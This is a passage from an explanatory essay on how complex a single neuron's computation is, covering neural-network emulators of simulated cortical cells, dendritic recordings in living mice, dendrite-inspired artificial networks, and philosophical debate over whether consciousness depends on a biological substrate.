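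Differences between synapses mattered more. Human synapses in the models differ from rat ones in two main ways: they have larger conductances, and their NMDA receptors switch on more steeply with voltage. The index rose only slightly with either difference alone but a great deal with both. On one branch of a human model, human synapses began to add superlinearly when about 35 were active at once, whereas 50 rat synapses still added linearly. This greater steepness is disputed, and Aizenbud and colleagues cite a 2022 study with contrary evidence. If human NMDA receptors switch on no more steeply than rat ones, much of the gap would disappear.

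The models also leave out all the voltage-sensitive channels in the dendrites, so they have no calcium spikes in the tufts of layer 5 cells and none of the unusual human dendritic spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded. Aizenbud and colleagues explain that few models with such channels have been checked against experiments. Including these channels could change the ranking of layers.

The released results complicate the figure of five to eight layers. With a three-layer network, all 24 cells, including the human ones, have an AUC above 0.992, so three layers are enough by the 2021 cutoff of 0.991. One of the 24 is a rat layer 5 cell from Hay and colleagues, whose model Beniaguev and his colleagues had used. Three layers gave it an AUC of 0.997, while Beniaguev and his colleagues' best three-layer network had reached 0.989 on the full cell. The dendritic channels, synapses, input and training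 all differ between the two studies, so it is unclear which accounts for the change.

*The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), Hebrew University's press release about the study, suggests in its title that the secret may lie in the power of a single brain cell. The study compared how predictable 24 simulated cells were. It did not connect the index to any mental ability in humans or rats.

### Faster stand-ins and trained neurons

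Other researchers have built emulators mainly to save computing time. Oláh and colleagues went on to fit their network to a detailed layer 5 cell and used copies of it to simulate a cortical circuit affected by Rett syndrome, a neurological disorder. The network was about as fast as an ordinary simulation for a single neuron. Davison and Appukuttan (2022) write in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, a commentary on the work, that it could be more than 10,000 times faster for large networks of similar neurons. They add that the trade-off between speed and accuracy needs further study.

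*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) combines the two approaches. It models the cell body as a single compartment with the usual equations, and uses a small network to learn the current that flows between the cell body and the dendrites. The network calculates how fast a few hidden variables change, as a differential equation would. The hybrid closely matched the cell-body voltage of a detailed model of a hippocampal pyramidal neuron, and ran up to 10 times faster. Here too, a small model could replace a large dendritic tree because it had its own state.

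An emulator can also help researchers find out what a cell can do. *What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint, carries out the plan of working backwards from the network to the neuron, using a method called TwinProp and a deep network that imitates a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell. The researchers use the network to calculate how changing each synapse's strength and position would affect the output, then adjust the detailed model's synapses accordingly. The trained model cell classified natural images and sounds much better than a perceptron or an integrate-and-fire neuron. It also computed exclusive-or and its ten-input extension, parity, where the output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are active.

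Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed the NMDA and other voltage-dependent mechanisms or collapsed the dendritic tree. Moldwin and Segev had found no advantage from these features, but they used a task that a point neuron could already solve.

A single threshold unit can't compute parity on ten inputs, but a network with a hidden layer of ten such units can. The first unit fires if at least one input is active, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 for an odd number of active inputs and 0 for an even number. Judged by this task alone, the cell is equivalent to ten units, while the 2021 emulation used 896. A task that a neuron can perform sets a minimum on its abilities, whereas an emulation has to reproduce everything the cell does in response to a given range of inputs, including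 details that may serve no purpose.

### Why some emulator always exists

In 1989, George Cybenko proved one version of the universal approximation theorem, and Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved another. The theorem concerns continuous functions of a list of numbers that each stay within a fixed range. Given enough units, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any such function to within any margin of error above zero for every input. The units' nonlinear function can be a rectifier or almost any other except a polynomial. The theorem does not give the number of units needed or a method of finding the weights.

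When inputs are only 0 or 1, a network can have one hidden unit for every possible input pattern. For example, a rectifier unit with weights (1, −1, 1) and a bias of −1 outputs 1 for the pattern (1, 0, 1) and 0 for the other seven. The output layer can then assign the right answer to each pattern. The seven-layer network takes in 195,534 zeros and ones (1,278 synapses over 153 milliseconds), so a network with one unit per pattern would need 2^195,534 units, a number with almost 59,000 digits.

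So it is unsurprising that a network can emulate a neuron, as it would be for any other device with a comparable input and output, but the size of the network is informative. Because 896 units were enough, or a few thousand parameters with the right design, the cell's function must be vastly simpler than an arbitrary function of the same inputs. It is still more than a weighted sum, since one unit was not enough.

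Chavlis and Poirazi (2021) point out in *Drawing Inspiration from Biological Dendrites to Empower Artificial Neural Networks* that networks of point neurons could in principle perform the same computations as dendrites, but would need more energy for spikes and more wiring between cells. On this view, dendrites reduce the energy and wiring the brain needs for a computation, but don't make possible anything that a network of simpler units could not do.

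Because a network that emulates a neuron gives only an upper bound on the size required, some theorists start from the neuron's anatomy instead. Agrawal (2025), in *Bounds on the computational complexity of neurons due to dendritic morphology*, argues that a neuron's nonlinear processes are limited in number and location, which puts its complexity somewhere between that of a threshold unit and that of a deep network with millions of units.

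### Complexity theory and uncomputability

Computational complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. The worst-case time to search a list for a name doubles when the list doubles in length, whereas the time to try every combination of on and off settings for a row of switches doubles with each added switch. The size of a neuron's emulator is a single number for a cell with a fixed set of synapses, so it doesn't measure growth. Measuring growth would require finding the smallest adequate network for neurons with more and more synapses, then checking whether its size increases in proportion to the number of synapses or much faster. Aizenbud and colleagues found that larger dendritic trees are harder to predict, which suggests that larger neurons may need larger networks, but they measured the errors of a network of fixed size.

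Uncomputability is a stronger notion. A problem is uncomputable if no procedure can solve it in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved uncomputable in 1936. Emulating a neuron is hard in a different sense, since a program did it and ran faster than the original simulation. The study could not have found anything uncomputable, because its target was a computer program. The number of layers has no bearing on whether living neurons do something that no program can do.

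### What the emulation leaves out

The AUC of 0.991 measures how closely the network matches a simulated neuron, not a living one. The emulator can learn errors in the biophysical model, and reproducing them would raise its score.

The synapses also have fixed strengths. In a living neuron they change with use, so the input/output function that the network learned describes the cell at one moment. To stay accurate, an emulator would need a rule for changing its own weights as the cell's synapses change. Some updates may be easy. When Oláh and colleagues shifted a potassium channel's opening voltage by 10 millivolts, they adapted their network by retraining only its upper layers for ten minutes. But they knew what had changed and had new simulations to train on.

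The simulation also simplifies transmitter release by having every input open the same conductance at a given synapse. A real synapse sometimes releases nothing when a spike arrives, and the amount it releases depends on how recently it was last active. Random failures would make the cell's spikes harder for any network to predict, which would lower the AUC without any extra computation in the cell. The dependence on recent activity, however, follows a rule that an emulator would have to learn, and it would probably need more parameters to do so.

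The published network sizes don't account for slower processes. A cell that expresses a gene may change its channels over hours, and dendritic spines can grow or disappear over days. Chemical signals from glia and from elsewhere in the brain also alter how readily a neuron fires. The 2021 simulations ran for six seconds each, and Spieler and colleagues trained their models on half-second stretches, with memory time constants of at most 500 milliseconds. The slow processes would be nearly constant over such short periods. An emulator that had to match a living cell for a week would need to include them, and the published sizes don't show how much larger it would be.

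## Whether working brains use the complexity of their neurons

Emulators, trained model cells and slice experiments show how a cortical neuron can respond to input that researchers choose, but a living brain may seldom supply such input. For example, a model human neuron can produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, but only if 25 tight clusters of synapses are active together. If neurons in an animal mostly receive input to which a much simpler unit would respond in the same way, reproducing a brain's activity would take fewer units per neuron than the 896 in the 2021 emulation.

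### Simple models under lifelike input

In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* (2018), Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues tested how well slice experiments predict a neuron's behaviour under busier conditions. They simulated several versions of one layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron that differed only in the ratio of NMDA to AMPA conductance at their synapses. They first activated up to 40 neighbouring synapses a millisecond apart, as a slice experiment might. The inputs added superlinearly at a ratio of 2, almost linearly at 1.25 and sublinearly at 0.67. They then gave the same cells sustained, fluctuating input from more than 800 synapses across the whole tree. The voltages at the cell body were nearly the same across versions, apart from a steady offset.

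Conversely, two versions that differed only in whether their NMDA receptors desensitised (responded less after repeated use) showed no difference in the slice-like test. Under sustained input, their voltages were only weakly correlated, because the same synapses were active again and again. Fogel and Ujfalussy (2025) add that drug experiments may also engage a neuron's channels differently than a living brain does.

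No one had recorded all of a neuron's inputs together with its output in a living animal, so Ujfalussy and colleagues used a biophysical model matched to dendritic recordings from mouse visual cortex. They sorted the excitatory synapses into 13 groups, placed the members of each group close together on the dendritic tree, and made the rates within each group rise and fall together between 5 and 20 signals a second. The model's dendrites then produced long depolarisations like those in the recordings, so the simulation was a fair test of whether dendritic nonlinearities affected the result.

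The researchers next fitted simpler models to the voltage at the cell body, after removing the cell's ability to fire spikes. These models consist of subunits that each filter their inputs over time, add them up and pass the total through an S-shaped curve. A single subunit, with or without the curve, explained about 90% of the variation in voltage, and a model with 23 subunits in six layers explained 91.5%.

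They refitted the models after varying how synchronous the input was, how fast it arrived and how many synapses were in each cluster. Linear models explained at least 80% of the variation in every case, and at least 90% when the input was consistent with the animal recordings. Extra layers added at most 2 percentage points. A single subunit also explained 95% of the variation for a granule cell of the cerebellum and over 90% for a pyramidal neuron of the hippocampus. For the pyramidal neuron, five subunits in two layers explained over 95%.

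A model that explains 90% of the variance in a neuron's voltage makes larger errors than that figure suggests. Its typical error is the square root of the unexplained share times the typical fluctuation in voltage. If the voltage typically fluctuates by 5 millivolts, the error is √0.10 × 5, or about 1.6 millivolts, compared with about 1.5 for a model that explains 91.5%. A voltage difference of about 1.5 millivolts can determine whether a neuron near its threshold fires. The extra subunits mainly improved predictions of large depolarisations, which are the ones that make a cell fire, so they may matter more for spikes than the 1.5-point improvement suggests.

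In the 2021 emulation, too, a one-layer network explained nearly as much of the voltage as a seven-layer one, but only on the kind of input it had been trained on. Ujfalussy and colleagues fitted a new model for each kind of input, which allowed a simple model to succeed each time. The two results are compatible if a neuron is nearly linear within any one kind of input but the best linear description changes from one kind to another. That would fit the shifting subunits in Wybo, Torben-Nielsen and colleagues' *Electrical Compartmentalization in Neurons* (2019). An animal's neurons probably receive several kinds of input as it sleeps, wakes and explores.

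The channels in the dendrites can affect a cell's response even when a linear description fits it well. When Ujfalussy and colleagues removed the voltage-dependent channels and the NMDA receptors from their layer 2/3 cell, a single subunit fitted it slightly better, but with very different filters. With the channels in place, each excitatory input had a larger and longer effect. The channels thus changed the weights and time constants in the sum. An artificial unit with a memory of recent input could include the same changes.

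The researchers also found that speed could matter more than location. They sent every input to a subunit through two parallel channels, with time constants of about 6 and 26 milliseconds and separate S-shaped curves. This improved the predictions more than increasing the number of subunits from one to 23. The fast channel behaved like AMPA receptors and the slow one like NMDA receptors combined with inhibition. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (2023) also describes several processing routes for the same input, and notes that most earlier models gave each synapse a single route determined by its location on the tree.

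### Voltage in the dendrites of living animals

*Dendritic spikes enhance stimulus selectivity in cortical neurons in vivo*, by Smith and colleagues (2013), reported the recordings that Ujfalussy and colleagues matched. Smith's group recorded from the dendrites of layer 2/3 neurons in the visual cortex of awake and lightly anaesthetised mice while the animals saw moving stripes at different angles. The dendrites produced long depolarisations with fast spikes on top, more often at some angles than at others. The study linked these events to the whole cell's sharper preference for one angle, which is direct evidence that dendritic nonlinearities affect what a neuron signals in a living animal.

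That evidence is limited because the experimenters did not record the voltage of the dendrite and the cell body at the same time. They used the spikes' statistics and calcium imaging, in which a dye or protein glows when calcium enters a cell, to infer that the fast spikes arose in the dendrites. But *Rethinking Single Neuron Electrical Compartmentalization*, a 2021 review by Francioni and Harnett, found "surprisingly little evidence for strong dendritic compartmentalization" in recent imaging of the living mouse cortex. *The dendritic engram* (2023) likewise notes that in most calcium studies the activity of dendrites and cell bodies was highly correlated during behaviour.

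Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, recorded voltage directly. They put a protein whose fluorescence changes with voltage into layer 2/3 neurons of the mouse barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. Two cameras focused at different depths filmed the cell body and several apical branches at once. The table compares anaesthetised mice with mice that were awake and quiet.

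| Measure | Anaesthetised | Awake |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between branches over 300 micrometres apart | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Highest correlation possible given camera noise | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Brief events in one branch only, per minute | 0.67 | 3.25 |
| Spikes travelling back from the cell body, per minute | 2.8 | 77 |

In the awake animals, about one local event occurred for every 24 spikes from the cell body. None of the local events set off a spike at the cell body. Wong-Campos and colleagues concluded that the apical dendrites worked largely as one electrical unit under these conditions.

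The awake figures allow more independence between branches than that wording suggests. Dividing 0.50 by the ceiling of 0.85 gives a rough noise-corrected correlation of 0.59, so the voltage in one branch would predict only about a third of the variation in a distant one. In the anaesthetised mice, the same correction gives 0.78, or about 60% of the variation. The count of local events includes only those shorter than 5 milliseconds, whereas NMDA spikes last tens of milliseconds. The cameras followed apical branches, while much of the slice evidence for NMDA spikes comes from basal ones.

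The researchers also shone light on single branches of neurons that carried light-sensitive channels, and the resulting depolarisation mostly stayed in the targeted branch. They therefore attribute the shared voltage mainly to similar synaptic input on different branches, not to tight electrical coupling between them. The branches could respond separately, but they received much the same input while the mice were resting or anaesthetised. They might receive different input during a demanding task.

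The strongest nonlinearity in these recordings acted on signals travelling from the cell body into the dendrites. When light made a cell fire a train of spikes, the first spike was about half as large in the distant dendrites as the later ones. Spikes 50 to 100 milliseconds after the start were 13% larger than those in the steady period that followed. A sudden rise in firing thus reaches the distant dendrites better than a single spike or a long, steady train. Wong-Campos and colleagues suggest that this matters for learning, since a strong depolarisation lets calcium into the dendrite and calcium triggers changes in synapses.

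Calcium can also differ between parts of a neuron that have nearly the same voltage. The channels that admit calcium respond so steeply to voltage that a small voltage difference between branches can produce a large difference in calcium, and the calcium spreads only about 2 micrometres within 100 milliseconds. This may help explain an earlier result from the motor cortex. In *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making*, Kerlin, Mohar and colleagues (2019) imaged calcium in the cell body and up to 300 micrometres of dendrite while mice made decisions based on touch. Most dendritic calcium signals coincided with activity across the whole cell, but the task-related signals differed between branches and clustered within them over about 10 micrometres.

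### Teaching signals in the apical dendrite

If dendrites affect learning more than they affect the next spike, an experiment that only predicts spikes could miss their main use. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in mice in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the researchers' department.

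In machine learning, backpropagation gives every weight its own correction, whereas in the brain a chemical such as dopamine sends the same signal to many neurons at once. A neuron that should become less active needs a different correction from a neighbour that should become more active. But researchers usually don't know which neurons should become more or less active for an animal to do better at a task, so they can't tell whether a signal is the right correction.

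Francioni and colleagues solved this problem by designing the task themselves. They chose two groups of layer 5 neurons, four or five in each, in the retrosplenial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, and used the neurons' activity to control the angle of stripes on a screen. Activity in the first group rotated the stripes towards a target angle, activity in the second rotated them away, and the mouse received a reward when the stripes reached the target. Six mice learned the task.

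The researchers imaged calcium near the cell body and further out on the apical dendrite of each neuron. Signals in the two places nearly always occurred together, so the researchers compared their sizes. For each neuron, they fitted a line that predicted the size of the dendritic signal from the size of the signal near the cell body. They then calculated each event's residual, the part of the dendritic signal that the line did not predict. If the line predicted a dendritic signal of 10 and the actual signal was 13, the residual was +3.

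Dendrites of the first group gave larger signals than predicted when the stripes moved towards the target and smaller ones when they moved away. Dendrites of the second group did the reverse. All six mice showed this pattern. A correction specific to each neuron would produce it, because the same movement of the stripes requires opposite changes in the two groups.

The signals were weak from moment to moment. About 20% of the 466 neurons had residuals that the researchers could predict from the activity of surrounding cells. In those neurons, a computer correctly classified 61% of events as larger or smaller than expected, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the residuals of a whole population, it distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials 63% of the time, and successful from unsuccessful trials before the outcome 57% of the time.

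To test whether the signals mattered for learning, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells in layer 1, at the surface of the cortex, that act on the apical dendrites. The teaching signals disappeared and the mice did not learn properly. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, but the inhibition also reduced how often the layer 5 neurons were active, so it may have disturbed more than the teaching signal. Francioni and colleagues do not settle how much the dendritic signals change synapses and how much they affect the neuron's immediate output.

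*Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (2026), a second study of movement, also found that the far dendrites carry information of their own. Mice learned to direct their licks at a particular spout. When they touched the wrong spout, they aimed a second lick towards the right one 54% of the time. The apical tuft encoded these corrections differently from the cell body.

A neuron far simpler than a deep network could produce these results. A model cell with one compartment for the cell body and another for the apical dendrite could hold an output and a separate correction. Living animals therefore provide good evidence for two compartments whose activity can differ, but much weaker evidence for dozens of branches that compute independently, which is what makes the emulating networks large.

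### Dendritic units in artificial networks

Engineers can ask the question from the other side by adding dendrites to artificial networks and seeing what improves. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, review these attempts:

- Hierarchical Temporal Memory gives each unit side branches that anticipate the next pattern in a sequence. It competes with leading methods at spotting anomalies in noisy data but does worse on text and images.
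- A vision system with circuits modelled on those of the eye matched vision transformers, a standard design for images, at classifying motion, and it needed much less training data.
- Dendritic network models connect units sparsely, as branches do, and remove connections during training. They perform competitively with less computation and memory.

Standard deep networks still do better on large tests of vision and language, and Hu and colleagues say that systematic comparisons are scarce.

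A network with dendrites can be smaller mainly because it has fewer connections. Suppose that a layer of 128 units receives an image of 784 pixels. If every unit connects to every pixel, the layer has 128 × 784 = 100,352 weights. If each unit instead has eight branches that connect to 16 pixels each, plus one weight per branch, the layer has 128 × (8 × 16 + 8) = 17,408 weights, about a sixth as many. An engineer could also leave out connections in a network without dendrites, so a test of whether the dendrites themselves help would have to compare the two designs with equal numbers of weights and equally sparse wiring.

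Hu and colleagues also see a parallel to dendrites in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which apply a learned curve to each connection instead of a fixed function to each unit. A unit in such a network computes

y = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …

where each φ is a separate learned curve. They report that these networks have reached higher accuracy than ordinary ones with fewer parameters. But each curve acts on one input at a time, while a dendritic branch responds to the combined activity of neighbouring inputs. With inputs of 0 or 1, any curve φ amounts to a weight plus a constant, so the unit just computes a weighted sum and cannot produce exclusive-or. The resemblance to a neuron is therefore loose.

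Dendrites may help more when a network has to learn several tasks in turn. Makarov and colleagues describe a model by Wybo and colleagues in which NMDA spikes on a neuron's dendrites changed how strongly it responded to its main inputs. A network of these units learned several tasks by changing only the feedback connections to the dendrites, leaving the weights it had learned for the main inputs unchanged. Ordinary networks often lose an old skill when training on a new one overwrites the same weights. Makarov and colleagues also cite a simulation in which neurons with active dendrites were better than linear ones at judging the direction of a movement when some of their inputs fired for the wrong direction.

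The other hoped-for gain is lower energy use, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. A network would use less power if stronger units let it keep most of its units silent. Hu and colleagues caution that ordinary graphics processors gain little from silent units because they carry out the full matrix calculation anyway, so the savings would probably require special hardware. Current AI systems are built almost entirely from point-neuron units, so the abilities they already have do not depend on dendrites.

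### What would show that the complexity is idle

Matthew Larkum, who led the recordings from human dendrites, titled a 2022 article *Are Dendrites Conceptually Useful?* One possible answer is that dendrites solve wiring problems. Long branches let a cell reach thousands of axons without each axon having to travel to the cell body, and on this view the currents in the branches mostly make up for the signal lost on the way. A theorist could then ignore dendrites when explaining what a circuit computes. The Transmitter's *Dendrites help neuroscientists see the forest for the trees* argues instead that dendrites link the study of single cells to the study of whole circuits.

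Dendritic spikes, which add to a neuron's complexity, use energy because the cell has to pump the ions back out. Chirimuuta argues in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) that evolved systems exploit the properties of their material to save energy. If so, the spikes probably have some benefit, but it could be shorter wiring rather than a richer computation.

An experiment could test whether the brain uses this complexity by recording the synaptic input to a whole neuron, along with its spikes, while an animal sleeps, rests and works at a task. Researchers would fit a model with a single subunit and a memory of recent input to data from one of these states, then use it to predict the spikes in the others. If it predicted them as well as a deep network fitted to the same data, the neuron's output would not depend on the complexity that the extra layers capture. If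 it failed each time the state changed, as the one-layer emulator failed on altered input, the brain would be using that complexity.

Drugs that block NMDA receptors can't settle the question alone. Ujfalussy and colleagues' simulations imply that a block would weaken and shorten each input's effect even in a neuron that adds its inputs almost linearly. Behaviour could therefore change because the inputs had become too weak rather than because the neuron had lost a computation. A fair test would be to restore the lost strength and duration by other means and check whether the cell's preferences and the animal's learning recovered.

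Circuit simulations offer a third test. *Introducing the Dendrify framework for incorporating dendrites to spiking neural networks* (2023) shows that models with only a few compartments reproduce many of the dendritic effects seen in experiments, but says that what dendrites contribute to networks is largely unexplored. Researchers could build the same circuit from detailed neurons, two-compartment neurons and point neurons, then compare how each version fires and how well it learns. If the two-compartment version matched the detailed one and the point-neuron version did worse, the brain would be using a separate apical compartment and little of the remaining complexity.

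## What it means to say that the mind depends on its substrate

Experiments like these could show how much of a neuron's complexity a brain uses, but not whether a mind needs neurons to use that complexity. The claim that a mind does need neurons is called substrate dependence, and it covers several theses that can be true or false independently. For example, one person may think that a computer could never do what a brain does, and another that a computer could do all of it and still feel nothing.

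The dendritic NMDA spike is a good test case. It is a long depolarisation that a branch produces when enough neighbouring synapses are active together. Its physics is well understood, and NMDA currents account for much of the depth of the network that emulated the 2021 cell.

### Mousetraps and computations

A function is multiply realisable if different physical mechanisms can perform it. Chirimuuta describes the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's example of a mousetrap. Mousetraps come in many designs, but each has to act on a mouse, so its parts need suitable physical properties, such as rigidity.

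Medium independence is a stronger property than multiple realisability. The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term in 1985 for formal systems, which consist of tokens and rules for changing them. In noughts and crosses, for example, players can use pencil marks, coins and buttons, or lights on a screen, and the game stays the same, because the rules depend only on which square holds which token. The material just needs enough distinguishable states to stand for the tokens. Every medium-independent process is multiply realisable, but the reverse does not hold. A mousetrap can be built in many ways, but it has to physically hold a mouse, which a pattern of lights on a screen cannot do.

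Piccinini (2018) uses the idea to define a computing mechanism as one whose function is to manipulate medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is whatever the mechanism works on, such as the voltage pulses in a chip. He counts the spikes of neurons as medium-independent vehicles. Haugeland begins with a mathematical object and asks what could embody it, while Piccinini begins with a physical mechanism and leaves out details. The difference matters for brains because nobody built them to embody a mathematical object.

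An NMDA spike fits both the mousetrap description and the computational one. As a step in signalling, it turns the total input to a branch into a response that is weak below a threshold and strong above it. The two-layer model represents this step as a function s of a number, and s(4) is 0.76 whether a graphics processor calculates it or someone works it out on paper.

An NMDA spike affects a neuron's output, but it also lets in calcium, which can change the strength of synapses. The spike normally starts only when glutamate binds to the NMDA receptor, though other molecules that fit the binding site can also activate the receptor, including the synthetic compound NMDA, for which it is named. An electronic component could replace the spike if a mind needs only the spike's effect on the neuron's output. If a mind needs the calcium or glutamate for some other reason, the component would have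 to handle those substances too.

### Whether neural signalling is medium independent

In separate 2022 papers, Chirimuuta and the philosopher Rosa Cao argued that signalling in the brain is not medium independent. Many materials can carry a voltage, but a neuron's spike triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, whose effects depend on the shapes of particular proteins and how strongly molecules bind to them.

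Zoe Drayson replied in 2025 that this objection rests on a misunderstanding of the claim. As Chirimuuta summarises her argument, the properties of neural tissue obviously affect how it processes information, as electrical conductivity affects how a chip does, but computation is still the implementation of a formal system, which does not require any particular material. Drayson can therefore accept every detail about magnesium and glutamate. These details explain how a branch applies its function, just as the physics of silicon explains how a chip adds.

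Drayson's reply works only if the brain implements a formal system. Corey Maley argued in 2023 that computational descriptions of the brain are models that neuroscientists devise from their data. Leaving physical detail out of a model does not show that the thing it describes implements a formal system. A weather model leaves out most facts about the air, but that does not mean the air runs the model's program. Chirimuuta goes further and says the claim that neural processes are medium-independent is empty until there is evidence that the brain implements a formal system.

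The seven-layer convolutional network and the far smaller ELM neuron are very different formal systems, yet both passed the same cutoff when emulating the same simulated cell. Their success gives no reason to think the cell implements one rather than the other.

Maley's second objection applies even if the brain does compute. An analogue computer represents a quantity by a physical magnitude and gets its answers from how that magnitude behaves. A capacitor draining through a resistor calculates exponential decay because its charge decays exponentially. Maley argued in 2021 that analogue computing is medium dependent. Chirimuuta agrees, and adds that neural computation is more like analogue computing than digital computing.

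Dendrites fit this picture well. A passive branch adds the currents from its synapses because charges add, and only the voltage represents the sum. It is less clear whether the NMDA spike fits. In the simple compartment with two stable voltages, an engineer could label the low one 0 and the high one 1 and ignore everything in between, as in a digital chip. But real branches in slices gave an S-shaped curve, and the size of the response varied with the strength, distance and timing of the inputs.

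Maley's view does not imply that only living cells can do what a dendrite does. A capacitor and a cell membrane are made of different materials but obey the same equation, and an analogue circuit could also include a component whose conductance rises with voltage as the NMDA receptor's does. On Maley's view, analogue computing needs a medium that behaves in the right way, which excludes many materials but not all non-living ones. Chirimuuta's thesis of practical medium dependence concerns the drawbacks of changing the medium, and she says that it applies whether or not the brain's processing counts as computation.

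These arguments are about processing, and applying them to experience takes a further step. Computational functionalism is the kind of functionalism that takes a mental state's causal role to be a computation. Piccinini points out that functionalism can be true without the computational version, since many things have functions without computing. Trapping a mouse is a function that requires no computation, and pain could be the same. In his post *Consciousness, Computation, and Cognition*, he describes conscious states as aspects of their lower-level realisers, partly functional and partly qualitative, and says that the functional part is not computational. Someone who agrees with him could accept an electronic substitute for the NMDA spike in a system that reasons but doubt that the system would feel anything.

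### Roles and realisers

The philosopher Ned Block develops that doubt in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, a 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. His subject is phenomenal consciousness, what it is like to have an experience. He distinguishes it from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, deciding and reporting. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he said machines may come to have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness.

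Block's argument depends on the difference between a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, and its realiser, the physical mechanism that produces the pattern. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when struck. Its realiser in glass is a disordered molecular structure, and in cast iron it is tiny cracks. Block thinks most theories of consciousness assume without argument that only the role matters. He proposes that the mechanisms underneath the brain's computations, which he calls subcomputational, may also be necessary for consciousness.

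Block's main candidate for what consciousness may depend on is the combination of electrical and chemical signalling. Comb jellies, which may be the earliest branch of the animal family tree, have a nervous system that Block describes as almost entirely electrical. The animals that people consider plausible candidates for consciousness, from insects to mammals, use chemical synapses as well. This is weak evidence, because chemical synapses may simply allow better learning and more flexible behaviour, an explanation Block himself considers. He also concedes that electrical synapses, like chemical ones, can inhibit. An NMDA spike would at least meet Block's criterion, because its receptors need a chemical transmitter, whereas electrical synapses pass current directly from cell to cell without one.

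Whether the spike is subcomputational depends on where one stands. The same chain of events has a role and a realiser at every level:

| Level | Role | What realises it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Turns the timing of its inputs into the timing of its spikes | Branches, dendritic spikes and the threshold at the axon |
| Branch | Responds strongly when enough neighbouring inputs coincide | The NMDA spike |
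| NMDA receptor | Passes current if glutamate is bound and the membrane is depolarised | Glutamate binding and the magnesium block |
| Magnesium block | Closes the channel at rest and frees it as the voltage rises | The ion's charge and the shape of the pore |

Whether a mechanism is subcomputational depends on the functional grain a theorist chooses. If each neuron is one element of a network, the NMDA spike is part of that element's internal mechanism. It is subcomputational, because another mechanism with the same input/output function could replace it. If the element is instead the branch, as it was for Poirazi and Mel, the spike is the element's output and therefore a step in the computation.

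According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block admits that one could describe the realisers as computing too, but answers that at some lower level there will be something that does not compute. Only a version of "it from bit", the idea that the physical world consists of information at bottom, would avoid this conclusion. For the NMDA spike, that level is not far down. The magnesium ion moves because it has an electric charge, and by Piccinini's definition that movement is no more a computation than a stone's fall.

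The answer shows that subcomputational mechanisms exist, but every machine has them. A transistor switches because an electric field moves charge through silicon, which is not a computation either. Block still needs a reason to think that the neuron's subcomputational mechanisms matter to experience while the chip's do not. He concludes that if biology is crucial, finding out why will take a breakthrough.

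*Does consciousness require biology?* objects that any realiser fills a causal role of its own at a lower level, so the dispute is about which level is crucial. A functionalist could then accept that consciousness needs something like NMDA spikes and define the roles at a finer grain, requiring branches that behave like dendritic branches, whatever they are made of. Block's position may be close to this, since Carroll understands him to accept that a system could be conscious if different chemical reactions carried out the same sort of physiology. The remaining dispute is whether a list of roles, however fine, can capture everything that matters about the physiology.

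The measured complexity of neurons does little to support Block's view. If a network of artificial units can reproduce something a neuron does, then a different mechanism can fill that role. The 896 units of the 2021 network predicted the simulated cell's spikes without containing anything that binds glutamate. If Block is right, the crucial mechanism is among the things an emulator leaves out, such as the movements of ions inside and outside the cell, and the emulator's size would not show whether those things matter.

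Block expects theories based on computational roles to treat a sophisticated AI system as a better candidate for consciousness than an insect, and theories based on realisers to favour the insect. The blogger thinks this underrates insects, since neuroscientists study computation in the brains of ants.

### Requiring something biological

Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, looked for the one claim about biology on which the possibility of conscious machines mainly depends. That claim, which he calls the biological requirement, is that being conscious requires having biological states, at least given our world's laws of nature.

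Saad chose the biological requirement because it covers views that narrower claims leave out. Biological reductionism, the view that every experience is identical with a biological state, would rule out conscious machines, but so would some views that deny this identity. A dualist, for example, may hold that experiences are not physical and that the laws of nature attach them only to biological states. Saad considers a broader claim, that every experience has a biological base. A base is a physical state that is enough to produce the experience and contains no smaller state that would be enough. This claim still leaves out hybrid views, in which the base is partly biological and partly something else, such as a relation to the surroundings.

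He also explains why studies of human brains cannot establish the requirement. Suppose researchers found that people were aware of a sound exactly when certain dendrites produced NMDA spikes. Awareness would then correlate perfectly with the spikes, but also with the role they play, which is to respond strongly to coinciding inputs. The human data would be the same whether or not a machine that filled this role without NMDA receptors was conscious.

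A system could also fit Block's thesis without meeting Saad's requirement. If engineers built an artificial membrane with synthetic channels that produced a spike by the same mechanism, it might have the subcomputational property that Block is looking for. It would not be alive, and whether it had biological states would depend on how one defines them. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* points out that one can reject computational functionalism without ruling out conscious machines, because some non-computational theories allow them.

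### Missing capacities and wrong materials

Biological naturalism is the usual name for the view that the biological details of nervous systems matter to having a mind. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) divides it into two kinds in the blog post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* On the capacity view, computers of familiar design cannot achieve some broad kind of functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires. On the material view, they could match a conscious animal in all such broad features and still lack consciousness, because consciousness depends on fine-grained processes that they do not have. He counts a feature as broad if an observer could easily see it from outside, or if it is a coarse mechanism such as a long-term memory store.

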